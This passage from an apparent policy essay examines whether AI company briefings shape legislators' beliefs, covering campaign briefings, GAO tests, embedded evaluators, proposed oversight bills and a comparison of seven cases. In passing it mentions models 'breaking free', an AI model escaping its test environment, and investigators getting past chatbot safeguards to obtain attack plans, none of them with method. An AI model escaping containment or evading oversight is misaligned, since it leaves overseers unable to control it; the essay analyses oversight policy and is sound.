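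### Private briefings from outside the companies

Campaigners give private briefings too. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI and opposes developing superintelligence, briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) reports that few of these politicians were up to date on AI, and that their small offices had little time to research it.

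If ControlAI is right, most of these politicians had heard little about AI from anyone, so companies had not crowded out other accounts among them. But ControlAI mostly met ordinary legislators, whereas executives such as Altman and Amodei had gone to the prime minister.

ControlAI briefs politicians to gain their public support for its campaign, and alarming them helps it win that support. Its warnings about extinction are no easier to check than Altman's forecasts of AGI. Unlike Altman, it has no AI model to sell, but politicians should still allow for its interest in persuading them.

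Someone from outside the AI companies may also have led the House session on manipulated AI models in April 2026. According to Axios, members said it gave them a new sense of urgency about regulating AI. August Pfluger wanted "guardrails" on the technology, and Andy Ogles was struck that most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf". Axios did not name the presenter, who could have been a government agency, a research group or a company that sells protection against such misuse. So the session cannot count as an independent briefing, although its message was awkward for any developer that relied on safeguards.

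OpenAI and Anthropic had more meetings. OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week, and the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, had been holding private round tables with technology executives. The number of meetings was evidently a poor guide to what impressed members. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff, while members attended the other session.

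Another closed-door demonstration left a prominent House Republican "scared", according to Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026), which retells a report by Punchbowl News. The member thought most colleagues did not understand what the technology meant.

Congress also has its own investigators. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that GAO investigators developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the products' safeguards. The GAO could test these products without a company demonstration, but it could not have tested an unreleased model in the same way.

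### Whether officials deferred to the companies

Officials could not simply defer to the industry when companies disagreed. IBM opposed the licences that Microsoft wanted, and Amazon told the Treasury that people could get round Anthropic's safeguards. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight than others, although a campaigner it interviewed said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

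Deference to companies is harder to detect where the companies agree with each other, for example that AI is important and that governments should spend more on it. An official who accepts both points may be deferring or may have good reasons of their own.

Many members of Congress have shown AI companies little deference. On 23 July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only two days earlier, and the bill's sponsors evidently did not wait to hear from Altman, who did not meet senators until the following week. In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

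Introducing a bill is easy for a politician, however. POGO reports that members of that Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of them intended to reduce harm. A legislator could sponsor several bills and still let companies decide which ones went forward.

The evidence of deference is stronger for the White House. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described officials and companies working together that August on secret safety measures. Lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc". Independent experts cannot point out flaws in measures agreed in secret, so this comes closer to crowding out than a long list of company lobbyists does. But the same White House had supported restricting Anthropic's models in June, over the company's objections, so it was not simply following the industry's advice.

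Money may explain some decisions that look like deference. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A member of Congress who votes with the companies may believe what they said in a briefing or fear that they will fund an opponent.

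Researchers could try to separate the influence of campaign spending from that of briefings by studying members who are about to retire. These members have less to fear from campaign spending, so if money is the main influence, they should agree with the companies less often once they have decided to leave. Their votes should change less if briefings had convinced them. The test would be imperfect because some members retire to work for the industry.

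### The advisers Congress gave up

Congress had its own experts on new technology in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding the office as part of a campaign to shrink government. Congress had created OTA in 1972 and put equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats on its board. OTA's staff wrote about 750 reports, which gave committees detailed accounts of technologies and the arguments over what to do about them.

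AI companies cannot have caused OTA's closure, since OpenAI was founded 20 years later. But it left members more dependent on outsiders when ChatGPT appeared. An office like OTA could have told House members how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how companies might profit from different rules, so they would not have had to learn all this from Altman.

Crowding out might explain why Congress did not revive the office after 2023, but critics would need evidence that members decided they could do without it because companies were briefing them. The published accounts of these briefings contain no such evidence. Congress had already gone without the office for more than 25 years, under both parties, so the briefings are hardly needed to explain why it continued to do so. Congress has also partly replaced the office by expanding the GAO's work on technology since 2019.

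Company funding for government jobs is a more likely cause of crowding out. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some government jobs have no funding or need outside money, and that companies can pay for them. A legislator with a company-funded adviser has less reason to hire an independent one. But another interviewee suggested that some companies may pay for such posts because badly written rules are bad for business.

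More independent expertise would not necessarily lead to stricter rules. The former congressional staffer thought offices with technical staff were sometimes less likely to support "the most extreme" forms of regulation. Critics who want Congress to hire its own experts should still want this even if those experts sometimes agree with the companies.

Britain is the clearest counterexample, because it set up AISI while the companies were briefing its prime minister.

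### Company money in AI research

Governments that want independent advice often ask academics, many of whom have ties to the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that a large majority of the computer science academics studied had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

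Officials may not know about these ties. Casper and colleagues examined an article by 17 authors that urged governments to require strong evidence before making far-reaching AI policy. They found that five had business ties the article did not disclose, and one of the five was a vice president at Meta. The authors later added a general note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not identify them. An official could easily have taken the article for the work of academics with no stake in the outcome.

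The count of participants in the Senate forums has the same weakness. It shows that university staff had 20 of the 174 places, but not who paid for their research.

A tie to a company does not prove that a researcher's conclusions are biased. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google for years and then left to warn about AI. Companies can still influence research without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics who already agree with them. Those academics may be sincere, but the extra money and computing power can help them publish more and reach more officials than colleagues who disagree.

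Stronger evidence would come from comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, or from cases where a company stopped a researcher from publishing. Birhane and colleagues list selective publication and control over access among the ways companies can skew findings, but they don't estimate how often this has happened in AI.

Casper and colleagues argue that if companies control much of the evidence, officials who insist on strong evidence before regulating give those companies a reason to withhold it. They therefore want the first AI laws to make companies produce and share information. This is a good argument for disclosure rules even if company accounts never crowded out independent ones, because governments would still need the information.

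### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to what its own employees have, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

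OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

An evaluator with an employee's access may be able to learn things that an official at a briefing cannot, such as how many tests a company ran and whether it searched its records for accidents. If someone from METR had been reviewing Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in January 2026, officials might have heard about that month's break-in long before August.

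How much officials learn depends on what the companies hold back. Redacting a customer's name does little harm, but redacting how a model escaped its test environment could remove the most important part of a report. Readers will see that something is missing but will not be able to judge whether the company had a good reason. Delays can matter just as much, because a report that comes out a month after Congress votes on a bill is too late to inform the vote, even if the company changed nothing. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who wants to keep working there may find it hard to refuse.

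The comparison with bank examiners is also too generous. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or refuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and let them in voluntarily. METR works inside both companies, so an official who reads reassuring reports about each may be relying on the same organisation's methods twice. Their reports are still much better than relying on the companies alone, but evaluators who need a company's permission to work still depend on that company, as critics complain.

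Congress could make the access compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). By early December it had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

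Government evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill, but they might depend on its former staff, as AISI partly does. They would also report to an administration with its own interests. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Members of Congress would so have reason to want reports from outside evaluators as well as from the government.

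### The seven cases compared

The table applies the five questions about whether a briefing formed an official's belief to each of the seven cases.

| Case | Beliefs before and after | Did officials repeat the speaker's words? | Who else told them? | Could anyone check? | Was the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on China (2017) and AGI (2025) | Officials were sceptical in 2017; Trump's views are unknown | No clear trace | The agencies' own inquiries in 2017; the press in 2025 | The China claim, yes; the AGI forecast, no | No evidence of the Chinese project; the forecast runs to January 2029 |
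| House dinner, 2023 | No survey; Johnson was worried before and after | Yes, Khanna did | MIT professors | The demonstration, yes; the claim about jobs, no | Not yet clear for jobs |
| Downing Street, 2023 | The government was already monitoring existential risk; its attention grew | "Existential", but ministers had used it before | Hinton, Bengio, open letters, advisers | Not at the time; AISI could later test models | Not yet known |
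| Senate forums, 2023 | Two senators said the forums surprised them | The $32 billion figure, from an older report | Unions, academics, civil rights groups | Some factual claims; few of the forecasts | Too many claims for one answer |
| Von der Leyen, 2025 | "Some expect" became "we expect" | Closely, but probably from public statements | Scientific reports and surveys were available | No | Depends on the meaning of "human reasoning" |
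| Mythos, 2026 | Sacks took the warning more seriously than earlier ones | No clear trace | AISI, banks' regulators abroad, rival companies | Yes, AISI did within about a week | Largely, though many flaws were less serious than Mythos rated them |
| Disclosures, July to December 2026 | Distrust grew, mostly for other reasons | No clear trace | METR, the NSA, British officials | The encryption findings, yes; omissions, no | The encryption discovery was valid |

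In none of the cases did anyone record officials' beliefs just before they met an executive and again afterwards.

Khanna and von der Leyen repeated executives' claims most closely, but with little visible effect on policy. Officials did not repeat the wording of the Mythos warnings, but within weeks they had summoned the banks and begun to discuss reviewing new models.

Independent information was available in every case, though sometimes only later. Some officials looked for it and others apparently did not. At least one American intelligence official checked Altman's claim about China, and Sunak's government paid for testers, but the Commission seems to have relied on three executives.

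Of the seven cases, the Commission's use of those executives comes closest to deference. It is also the only case with no known private briefing on the claim beforehand.
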